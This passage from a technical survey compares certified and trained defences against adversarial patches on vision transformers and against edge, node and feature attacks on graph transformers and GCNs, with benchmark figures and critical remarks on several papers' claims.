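2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the answers under these pairs agree with the dissenting answer, return it.
3. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the model to classify the clean picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. Suppose it does, and an attacker then adds a patch. Call a mask that covers the patch $M$. The defence could go wrong in any of the three steps, and $M$ prevents each error:

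- The answers in step 1 can't all be wrong, because the answer under $M$ is correct.
- A wrong dissenting answer can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks is $M$. With $M$ in place the patch is gone and the answer is correct, so it contradicts the wrong one.
- A wrong majority can't win in step 3, because $M$ would then be a dissenter. Every pair that includes $M$ gives the correct answer, so step 2 would already have returned it.

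This holds whatever the attacker paints, even if they know exactly how the defence works. But the condition refers to the clean picture and its true label, so a tester can check it only on labelled test data. On a new picture, the model can give the same answer under every mask and still be wrong.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer with PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent without the defence. A prediction takes 36 model runs if all masks agree and up to 666 if they disagree. Predictions took 672 milliseconds per image on average. Xiang and colleagues reduced this to 79 milliseconds by using fewer, larger masks, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent.

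Chattopadhyay and colleagues list this 62.1 per cent beside their own 78.8, but the two figures are not comparable because PatchCleanser's covers every possible patch of the stated size, while theirs covers one particular attack. Among the defences in their table that others had also measured under attack, the best reached 74.3 per cent.

The proof is only useful if the model can recognise partly hidden objects. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to convolutional networks that read road signs, and it certified only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the pictures. A single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. Training the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks raised certified accuracy to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent. For the larger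 network, clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) found that training with masks also helps on ordinary photographs. PatchCleanser can be used with any classifier, but the classifier may need retraining to get a good result.

### Smoothed vision transformers

Salman and colleagues show the model only a narrow column of the picture at a time and let the columns vote. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 overlapping columns, each 19 pixels wide. A patch of width $m$ can touch at most $\Delta = m + b - 1$ columns of width $b$, so a 32-pixel patch affects at most 50 of the 224 votes. Each affected vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which changes the lead by two. The result is certain if

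$$n_{\text{winner}} > n_{\text{runner-up}} + 2\Delta$$

An attacker could overturn a lead of up to 100 votes, so a lead of 130 (170 votes to 40) is large enough, but a lead of 90 (150 to 60) is not. Unlike PatchCleanser's check, this one needs no label. If the lead on a new picture is large enough, no patch of the assumed size can have changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

A transformer suits this method because it can drop the blank tokens, leaving 28 to 42 of the 196 in most views. The 224 runs therefore took 31.5 seconds for 1,024 pictures, only about 33 times the 0.95 seconds that the undefended model took. Using every tenth column cut the time to 3.2 seconds, about 3.4 times that of the undefended model.

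Accuracy falls more than with PatchCleanser, since a narrow strip often doesn't show enough of the object. With all the columns, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 69.3 per cent, compared with 81.8 for the undefended model, and certified accuracy against a 2 per cent patch was 38.3 per cent. Using only every tenth column reduced clean accuracy to 68.3 per cent and certified accuracy to 36.9 per cent. Widening the columns to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2 per cent with almost no loss of certified accuracy, but nearly doubled the running time.

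### Cheaper certificates

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) runs the early layers only once, with attention restricted to small groups of tokens so that a patch can't spread its influence across the picture. It then applies PatchCleanser's masks to the internal values and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask. Masking at a later layer leaves fewer layers to repeat.

They compared the defences on ImageNet with a 2 per cent patch, using one workstation graphics card. Accuracies are in per cent.

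| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| Smoothed transformer, most robust | 73.2 | 38.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed transformer, fastest | 67.3 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, switch halfway | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, switch after the last attention layer | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |

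The fastest PatchCURE model in the table is only 1 per cent slower than the undefended one and beats both smoothed transformers on every measure. It has lower certified accuracy than PatchCleanser partly because its masks hide more. Its early layers process the picture in seven vertical strips, and a 32-pixel patch can touch two of them, so each mask must hide at least two sevenths (29 per cent) of the picture, compared with 8 per cent for a PatchCleanser mask. The model also has to be trained with the restricted attention, so PatchCURE, unlike PatchCleanser, can't be used with an existing classifier.

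*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent at the same patch size, with only one round of masking. The masks are placed so that each possible patch position is covered by six masks. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

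Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the correct label. If a patch fools the model under all but seven masks, the correct label appears seven times instead of six, and the defence returns the wrong majority label. The 75.5 per cent is therefore not certified as PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent is. Lyu and colleagues also describe the method as faster, but give no running times. Their formula requires 1,176 masks in this setting, more than the 666 runs in PatchCleanser's worst case.

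A defence can certify more pictures if it makes a weaker guarantee, promising an alarm instead of the correct answer. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alarm whenever its predictions for masked copies of a picture disagree. In the PatchCURE comparison, it certified 74.3 per cent of pictures at 2.5 pictures per second, while a PatchCURE version certified 64.7 per cent at 196.8 pictures per second. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which is a serious problem for a vehicle with no driver to take over.

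### Larger patches, and more than one

Every certificate here assumes a maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, PatchCleanser may have no mask that covers it, and the proof fails. A defender can assume a larger patch, but this requires larger masks, which lower certified accuracy. With masks sized for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, or 8 per cent of the picture, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1 per cent. For 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, it was 20.5 per cent, although clean accuracy stayed above 80 per cent. The creased patches that Cools and colleagues tested were even larger.

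The patch's shape also affects certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 500 ImageNet pictures against any rectangular patch covering 1 per cent of the picture, including long thin ones. Certified accuracy was 49.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for a square patch of the same area.

Two patches are harder to defend against than one of the same total area. Certified accuracy was 45.8 per cent against two 1 per cent squares and 63.2 per cent against a single 2 per cent square. Against two patches, the defence must use pairs of masks instead of single masks, and check every pair of pairs. With 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations to certify from 666 to 82,251.

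For a smoothed transformer, a larger patch only raises the lead that the winning class needs. With 19-pixel columns, a 64-pixel patch requires a lead of more than 164 votes out of 224, and two separate 32-pixel patches require more than 200. For patches 94 pixels or wider, the required lead exceeds the number of votes, so no image can be certified.

STRAP-ViT has no such formal limit, but its user must choose how many tokens to alter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered four tokens against two or three patches and eight against four or five. A defender who doesn't know the number of patches can't match the setting to it in this way. They warn that altering too many tokens harms clean accuracy, but they list the same clean accuracy, 80.1 per cent, for the multi-patch and single-patch tests, so the effect of the higher setting on clean accuracy remains unknown.

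## Graph transformers, and training against attacks instead of adding a layer

In a *graph transformer*, every node can attend to every other node. Attention by itself does not use the edges, so without added information about them, the model would treat the graph as an unordered collection of nodes. Vision transformers have the same problem with images, so developers add position information to every token to record where its square lies in the picture.

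### How a graph transformer encodes position

Developers derive this record from distances, random walks or the graph's spectrum. Graphormer uses distances. It learns a number $b_s$ for each distance $s$ and adds it to the ordinary attention score $w_{ij}$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij} + b_{s(i,j)})}{\sum_m \exp(w_{im} + b_{s(i,m)})}$$

where $s(i,j)$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$. If $b_1$ is 2 higher than $b_5$, a direct neighbour gets about 7.4 times as much attention as an otherwise identical node five steps away. Graphormer also learns a list of numbers for each possible count of neighbours and adds it to the node's features.

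GRIT records the probability that a random walk gets from node $i$ to node $j$ in one step, two steps and so on, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. These probabilities are the entries of $M = D^{-1}A$ and its powers, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours.

Spectral encodings come from the *Laplacian*, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian assigns one number to every node. In the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, the numbers change little along edges, so nodes in the same dense group get similar values. SAN and GPS take ten to twenty of these eigenvectors as input.

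A false edge can therefore affect many more nodes than the two it joins. If it connects two distant groups of 20 nodes each, it can shorten the paths between all 400 pairs across the groups, and Graphormer then changes the attention between each pair.

### Making the encodings smooth enough to attack

Gradient attacks on graphs let an edge take any value between 0 and 1, so a node can have 2.3 neighbours. Graphormer has one vector for two neighbours and another for three, but none for 2.3, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Eigenvectors are a problem because they are not unique. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one, and if two eigenvalues are equal, there are infinitely many valid choices. If two eigenvalues are close but not equal, the gradient becomes unstable.

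A *continuous relaxation* replaces such a component with a smooth substitute while the attacker searches. *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) developed substitutes for three designs, and *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, TMLR, 2025) extended the method to five. The method requires a substitute to give exactly the original output on any real graph, change continuously between graphs, and add little computation.

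| Model | Source of position information | Substitute during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Neighbour counts and shortest paths | Interpolation between whole numbers |
| GRIT | Random walks | None needed |
| SAN | Spectrum, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | Estimated spectrum; attention weighted by edge probability |
| GPS | Spectrum, and message passing beside the attention | Estimated spectrum; messages weighted by edge probability |
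| Polynormer | No encoding; attention among neighbours comes before global attention | Attention weighted by edge probability |

For a node with 2.3 neighbours, the relaxed Graphormer adds 70 per cent of each value in the list for two neighbours to 30 per cent of the corresponding value in the list for three. For paths, it sets the length of an edge to 1 divided by its probability, so an edge with probability 1 has length 1 and an edge with probability 0 is infinitely long. If two nodes are four steps apart, a new edge between them with probability 0.4 has length 2.5 and shortens the path. With probability 0.1, the new edge has length 10, so the shortest path is still four.

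The relaxed attention in SAN multiplies each node's share by the probability $p_{ij}$ that the edge exists:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\exp(w_{ij})}{\sum_m p_{im}\exp(w_{im})}$$

Foth and colleagues estimate the change in the spectrum directly instead of differentiating the eigendecomposition. If the attack changes the Laplacian by $\delta L$, the eigenvalue for eigenvector $u_i$ changes by about $u_i^\top \delta L\, u_i$. A similar formula approximates the change in the eigenvectors.

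They also let the attacker inject nodes. During the search, each injected node is weighted by the probability that it is connected to the graph. If it has two possible edges to existing nodes, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its weight is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

### How well the five models withstood the attacks

Foth and colleagues ran evasion attacks with full knowledge of each model on the first 50 test graphs of each dataset. Each attack took 125 gradient steps, sampled 20 ordinary graphs from the resulting probabilities and kept the most damaging one.

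CLUSTER consists of artificial graphs with six groups of nodes, and the model must assign every node to its group. The two fake-news datasets cover politics and celebrities. Each graph is a tree of users who retweeted an article, and the model decides whether the article is fake. In these two datasets, the attacker adds users from other trees as retweeters, so the added users have genuine features, and the graph is still a valid tree.

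On the fake-news data, changing 2 per cent of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, leaving it about as good as random guessing between the two possible answers. The average tree has 131 nodes for political news and 58 for celebrity news, so 2 per cent is one to three added retweets.

The table gives accuracy in percent at fixed budgets. The last column shows results for the strongest version of the adaptive attack. The random search tried many random changes and kept the most damaging.

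| Model, data and budget | Clean | Random search | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, CLUSTER, 1% | 77.9 | 66.5 | 46.8 |
| GRIT, CLUSTER, 1% | 79.0 | 69.1 | 44.1 |
| SAN, CLUSTER, 1% | 76.1 | 65.7 | 53.9 |
| Graphormer, political news, 10% | 92.0 | 85.0 | 66.5 |
| SAN, political news, 10% | 86.0 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Graphormer, celebrity news, 10% | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| SAN, celebrity news, 10% | 98.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 |

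GRIT's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 34.5 per cent on one news dataset and from 84.0 to 73.5 per cent on the other. The paper lists the larger drop under political news, but the two columns appear to be swapped, judging by the other models' clean accuracies.

Foth and colleagues describe SAN as remarkably robust on the news data, but part of that apparent robustness may be due to a weak attack. On celebrity news, the gradient attack did no better than random search, and on Reddit Threads, a set of discussion graphs, it did worse than an attack transferred from a GCN. Athalye and colleagues say one symptom of gradient masking is that random guessing finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Foth and colleagues suggest that the estimated spectrum may add noise to the gradient.

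The CLUSTER results are partly due to the dataset, which has only one labelled node in each of its six groups. Most of the attack's changes involved these six nodes. When Foth and colleagues protected these nodes' edges, the strongest attack left Graphormer at 60.0 per cent and GRIT at 65.3 per cent.

Relaxing more components didn't always help the attacker. On CLUSTER, relaxing only the neighbour counts reduced Graphormer's accuracy to 46.8 per cent, while relaxing the paths as well reduced it only to 52.6. With the labelled nodes protected, accuracy was 68.5 per cent after relaxing only the neighbour counts and 60.7 after relaxing only the paths. A tester should therefore try each relaxation separately and keep the worst result for each input.

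These tests don't establish whether graph transformers are more robust than message-passing networks. On CLUSTER, all the transformers were more accurate than the message-passing networks under attacks with small budgets, but they also had higher clean accuracy. On the news data, a plain GCN withstood the attack considerably better than some of the transformers.

Edge filters such as GNNGuard, which look for connected nodes that are dissimilar, would find little sign of an attack in the news data. Foth and colleagues measured how closely each node resembled its neighbours, and no attacked tree scored lower than the trees in the training data. This gives a defender good reason to change the model itself.

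### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is the main alternative to a robustness layer. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker chooses from the set of permitted changes $\mathcal{B}$, such as all ways of adding up to five edges. The outer problem is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with $k$ steps of a gradient attack before each update.

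Each of the $k$ attack steps requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as usual, but predictions take no more than before. ProAttention and repeated masking slow down every prediction. For a service that answers millions of requests with a model it seldom retrains, the computation saved on predictions can easily exceed the extra computation used in training. A developer who can't retrain the model, or has no labelled data, can't use this kind of training.

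"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. It uses each batch of examples $k$ times in a row and updates both the attack and the model each time. It makes only $1/k$ as many passes through the dataset, so the number of updates stays the same.

Foth and colleagues adapted this method to graphs, but lost much of its saving in computation. The attack and the model need separate passes because they use different losses and the model trains on whole edges, not fractions. The model also has to process the graphs in a batch one at a time. Training therefore takes at least $2B$ times as many model runs as usual, where $B$ is the number of graphs in a batch. For a batch of 32, that is 64 runs instead of one. Each run handles a single graph, so the amount of arithmetic only about doubles, but the hardware can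 no longer process the batch in parallel. Every altered graph also needs new position encodings, which developers normally compute once before training.

The objective trains the model only against changes in $\mathcal{B}$, and its coverage of those changes depends on how well the attack searches them. Training a model on injected retweets does not expose it to altered features, and nothing in the objective protects it against them.

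### What adversarial training recovered on graph transformers

Foth and colleagues trained Graphormer and a GCN this way on both news datasets. Graphormer had been among the most fragile models. After training against injection budgets of 5 to 15 per cent of the edges, it became much more robust on both datasets and clearly surpassed the GCN, which gained little from the same training. They report these results only as curves, and they didn't train the other four transformers this way.

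This is probably because a GCN's neighbour weights are fixed by the number of neighbours each node has, so the network can't learn to give a suspicious neighbour less weight. Attention weights depend on content, so training can lower them for suspicious neighbours. Foth and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gosch and colleagues, which found that message-passing networks also benefit more from adversarial training when they can learn how to combine their neighbours.

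Training and testing both used node injection with the same search method, so the results don't show whether the hardened Graphormer would also resist edge removal or altered features.

### The separation principle for feature attacks

Most of the graph defences discussed so far have nothing to remove when an attacker alters features and leaves the edges alone. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the worst such attack on a simplified GCN. They drop the nonlinear function $\sigma$ from each layer. If the attacker adds $\Delta X$ to the table of features, the output then changes by

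$$\hat{A}^{L}\,\Delta X\, W$$

where $\hat{A}$ holds the GCN's fixed weights between nodes, $L$ is the number of layers and $W$ is the product of the matrices learned in training. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible while keeping the sum of the squared feature changes within $\gamma$. The best choice for node $i$ is

$$\Delta X_i = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\sqrt{d_i+1}}{\sqrt{\sum_u (d_u+1)}}\; w_1$$

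The fraction depends only on the graph, since $d_i$ is the node's number of neighbours. The vector $w_1$, the direction in feature space that $W$ amplifies most, depends only on the trained weights. This split is called the *separation principle*.

The square root comes from message passing. If each node in a connected graph holds the value $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, a round of message passing leaves the values unchanged, while every pattern orthogonal to this one shrinks. An attacker who wants a change to survive all $L$ rounds should therefore make it proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$. A node with 15 neighbours then gets a change twice as large as a node with three, because $\sqrt{16}$ is twice $\sqrt{4}$. Nodes with few neighbours are still easier targets, but changing a well-connected node affects more of the others.

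SepAttack, the attack based on this formula, needs no gradients. Its single-target version changed five words per paper in Cora and altered the prediction for 23.0 per cent of targets, compared with 19.5 per cent for Nettack. It took 5 milliseconds per target, while Nettack took 352. Most predictions did not change, which fits the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that changing a few features seldom fools a GCN.

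An attacker who can alter every node does far more damage. With a total squared change of 100, SepAttack lowered accuracy on Cora-ML from 85.5 to 28.1 per cent. Both the direction of the change, $w_1$, and its distribution over the nodes mattered. Accuracy was 85.4 per cent with a random direction and 74.3 per cent with a random distribution.

The formula gives the worst case only for the simplified network. Against the real one, PGD with 40 steps lowered accuracy more than SepAttack did on all four citation networks that Mafi and colleagues tested. On Cora-ML, PGD lowered accuracy by 76.2 points, compared with 57.4 for SepAttack.

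### Cheaper training from the same formula

SepAT, the training method that Mafi and colleagues built on this result, uses the formula in place of the $k$ attack steps. At each update it computes the perturbation $\Delta X$ for the current weights and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{u}\Big(\lVert f_\theta(X+\Delta X)_u - f_\theta(X)_u\rVert^2 + \lVert f_\theta(X-\Delta X)_u - f_\theta(X)_u\rVert^2\Big)$$

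The sum runs over the $n$ labelled nodes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model has to keep its output steady when the features move in either direction. Both signs are needed because the network's nonlinear function passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, so opposite changes can have different effects. Shrinking the weights alone wouldn't help because it reduces the attack's effect and the gaps between the class scores by the same factor.

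Finding $w_1$ takes very little work, about 10,000 multiplications per update on Cora. The penalty still needs the model's output for two altered inputs as well as the clean one, so training should take roughly three times as much computation as usual, compared with eleven times for ten PGD steps. Mafi and colleagues give no training times. Their results under SepAttack, with the same budget of 100, are as follows (accuracy in per cent):

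| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

SepAT recovered 38 per cent of the lost accuracy on Cora and 33 per cent on CiteSeer. On PubMed it recovered 2.0 points but lost 2.2 points on clean data, so it was not worth using there. Mafi and colleagues say this is because SepAT protects only along $w_1$, while most of the damage on PubMed comes from how the attack distributes its changes over the nodes. But the penalty uses the complete perturbation, including that distribution, so their explanation doesn't fit the method as they describe it.

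The size of the gain on Cora is also uncertain. In another of the paper's tests with the same attack and budget, an ordinary GCN kept 65.4 per cent accuracy on Cora instead of 16.0. The two tests used different data splits, but the paper doesn't explain why that would make the attack do almost four times as much damage in one as in the other.

SepAT has been tested only against SepAttack, the attack it trains against. PGD was the obvious next test because it does more harm to an ordinary GCN. SepAT defends against SepAttack with little compute, but there is no evidence yet that it protects against other attacks.

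### A test on money-laundering patterns

*Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies adversarial training to detecting money laundering. Accounts are nodes and payments are edges. Two accounts may exchange many payments, and an adjacency matrix with a single 0 or 1 per pair of accounts can't represent each payment separately. Heijmans uses an *incidence matrix* instead, with a row for each account and a column for each payment.

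The attacker in this test can redirect a payment to another account but can't delete it, because a bank keeps its records. During the search, each payment has a probability of being redirected and a probability for each possible new recipient. If a payment is redirected with probability 0.2 and its two possible new recipients have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the relaxed matrix assigns 0.8 of the payment to the old recipient and 0.15 and 0.05 to the new ones.

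The data were artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The model had to recognise eleven patterns around each account, such as many incoming payments or money that returns to its origin after two to six steps. Heijmans measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent if the model ranks every account with a pattern above every account without it.

An attack that redirected 10 per cent of the payments lowered the average score from 99 to 80 per cent, considerably more than random redirection did. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to about 88 per cent, recovering a little under half of the loss, and left the clean score near 99. Training against attacks that redirected only 0.5 per cent of payments gave most of this benefit, so the protection extended to attacks of the same kind that were twenty times larger.

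A bank that monitors simple statistics might not notice the attack. Heijmans added a term that penalises changes in the number of two- and three-step cycles. A small weight on this term kept the cycle counts close to the original and left the attack almost as damaging.

The scores may overstate how many errors the attack caused, because a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the label in the original network. Redirecting one payment in a five-step cycle breaks the cycle, so a model that no longer detects it may be correct. Cycles of five and six steps showed the largest drops, from near 100 to below 65 per cent. Some of the apparent robustness after training could likewise come from the model learning to report broken cycles. Recomputing the labels after each attack would separate the model's errors from changes in the correct answer.

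Heijmans acknowledges that the test covers pattern detection, not real cases of laundering, and that the attack leaves amounts, currencies and dates unchanged. A real launderer could alter all three, but could redirect payments only from accounts they control, whereas the attack in the thesis can redirect payments from any account. Ten per cent of the network would be about 4,900 payments.

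## Adding noise to the input: randomized smoothing and diffusion purification

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many of the answers an attacker can change. This makes it possible to prove that no attack within a stated budget will succeed, whereas adversarial training leaves open the possibility that a better search would find one. The method works with any classifier because the proof uses only the model's answers.

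### How a vote becomes a certificate

For images the noise is usually Gaussian, meaning that each number in the picture changes by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ is the ordinary classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = y\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Its certificate takes three steps:

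1. Classify $N$ noisy copies and count the answers.
2. From the counts, work out a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of the leading class and an upper bound $p_B$ on that of the runner-up.
3. Turn the two bounds into a radius:
$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

No change to the picture with a Euclidean length below $R$ can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies below 1.28. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the leading class has a probability of at least 0.9, all other classes together have at most 0.1, and the radius $R$ is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

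Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019 by finding the worst possible classifier. Suppose an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$, which moves the centre of the bell curve. Of all classifiers that give the leading answer with probability $p_A$ on the original, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its probability of giving the same answer falls to

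$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, the winning class keeps at least 75 per cent of the votes after a shift of 0.3 and at least 50 per cent after a shift of 0.64, where another class could tie with it. Real networks rarely behave as badly as this worst case, so they often withstand larger shifts than their certificates guarantee. *EvA* (2025), a paper about attacks on graphs, gives the simplest form of the same test, in which the answer is safe as long as the winning class's worst-case share stays above one half.

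The radius limits the total length of the change, so a change spread across the whole image can alter each number only slightly. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly can move each one by $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3/255. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the same length allows only 0.4/255 per number, far below the 4/255 or 8/255 that testers often allow.

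### How many copies the vote needs

Nobody can compute the vote's true probabilities for a large network, so the defence estimates them by sampling and allows for sampling error. Even if all $N$ copies get the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability stays below 1. With an allowed error of 1 in 1,000, the bound is $0.001^{1/N}$. At a noise level of 0.5, this caps the radius at 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 2.17 with a million, so 10,000 times as much computation gives less than three times the radius.

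More noise raises the radius for a given vote but makes the picture harder to classify, so developers normally train the classifier on noisy pictures. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such a classifier on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25 and 10,000 copies per picture. Its clean accuracy was 75.8 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 56.5 per cent at a radius of 0.3, 41.0 per cent at 0.5 and 26.2 per cent at 0.7.

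### Why graphs need two kinds of noise

Gaussian noise doesn't suit graph edges, which either exist or don't. Flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability also fails on real graphs, because nearly all entries are 0. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes with about six neighbours each. A flip probability of 1 per cent gives every node about 28 random neighbours, which obscure the real ones, but removes only 1 per cent of the real edges, far too few to certify much.

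Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability, $p_-$, for deleting an existing edge and another, $p_+$, for adding a missing one. In one test, they set $p_-$ to 0.4 and $p_+$ to 0.00002. On Cora-ML this deletes 40 per cent of the edges and adds about one random neighbour for every 18 nodes. The same scheme works for features that are also mostly zeros, such as lists of words.

A simple case shows how the certificate works. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, each with probability 0.8, and a node gets the same answer in 90 per cent of the noisy copies. An attacker now removes $r$ edges. In a share $0.8^r$ of the original copies, the noise had removed those edges anyway, so these copies look just like copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, all the wrong answers fall among them. The winner then keeps a share of at least

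$$1 - \frac{0.1}{0.8^r}$$

This stays above one half for up to seven deleted edges. If the noise deleted edges with probability 0.4 instead, the limit would be one edge.

Added edges are harder to certify. A copy of the attacked graph looks like a copy of the original only if the noise deletes every false edge, so the guaranteed share is $0.9 \times 0.8^r$, which is enough to certify only two additions. Noise that also adds edges helps because it makes false edges less unusual. With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.2$, a false edge is present in 40 per cent of the copies of the attacked graph, and the noise adds an edge in the same place in 20 per cent of the copies of the original.

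In the general case, an attacker adds $r_a$ edges and deletes $r_d$. The method sorts all possible noisy graphs into groups by the number $q$ of these disputed edges that the noise has flipped. Within a group, every noisy graph is more likely to come from the original than from the attacked graph by the same factor:

$$\eta_q = k_+^{\,q-r_d}\; k_-^{\,q-r_a}, \qquad k_+ = \frac{p_+}{1-p_-}, \quad k_- = \frac{p_-}{1-p_+}$$

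The worst classifier places its correct answers in the groups with the highest factor, since those lose most of their probability under the attack. There are $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups regardless of the graph's size, whereas an earlier method needed a number that grew with the fourth power of the number of nodes. On ImageNet images, the new grouping cut the calculation time, excluding model runs, from four days to 2.5 milliseconds and certified just as many images.

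Bojchevski and colleagues compared noise settings by the largest number of feature changes they could certify for a GCN, averaged over its nodes:

| Noise setting | Deleted features | Added features |
|---|---|---|
| $p_+ = p_- = 0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.6$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_+ = 0.01$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $p_+ = 0$, $p_- = 0.8$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million noisy graphs and certified all of Cora-ML's test nodes in under 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. The time per node is low because each run of the GCN classifies every node at once, so certifying only one node would take almost as long. Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to features, and added edges were hardest. They concluded that none of their graph models was really robust.

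Treating the model as a black box also makes these certificates understate its robustness. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* instead uses knowledge of message passing. It blocks messages at random and calculates how likely a message from an attacker's node is to reach its target, which yields certificates against attackers who control whole nodes.

### Cleaning the noisy graphs before the vote

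Noise strong enough to certify robustness to many added edges can destroy the graph's structure. With $p_+ = 0.2$, each node in Cora-ML gains about 560 random neighbours. At this noise level, Lai and colleagues measured a GCN's accuracy at 14.0 per cent, with or without an attack. Its certified accuracy was the same for 5, 10 and 20 added edges, probably because it gave nearly every node the same label regardless of the graph, so adding edges couldn't change its predictions.

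To fix this, they clean each noisy copy before passing it to the GCN. The best of three versions, SimAug, learns from the node features which nodes are likely to share an edge. It then deletes unlikely edges from the noisy graph and adds likely ones, in numbers that match the amount of noise. The certificate still holds because it applies to any classifier, including the cleaning step and GCN combined. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML with 10,000 noisy copies. Lai and colleagues used $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 0.8$ against deletions, and $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.6$ against additions.

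| Attack and defence | Clean | Certified, 5 edges | 10 edges | 20 edges | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, smoothing alone | 78.1 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 48.8 | 21 s |
| Deletions, with SimAug | 79.3 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 61.4 | 58 s |
| Additions, smoothing alone | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 573 s |
| Additions, with SimAug | 75.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 513 s |

These tests are stricter than most earlier ones because they exclude the test nodes from training. A model trained on a graph that includes those nodes can memorise the clean graph and appear more robust than it is.

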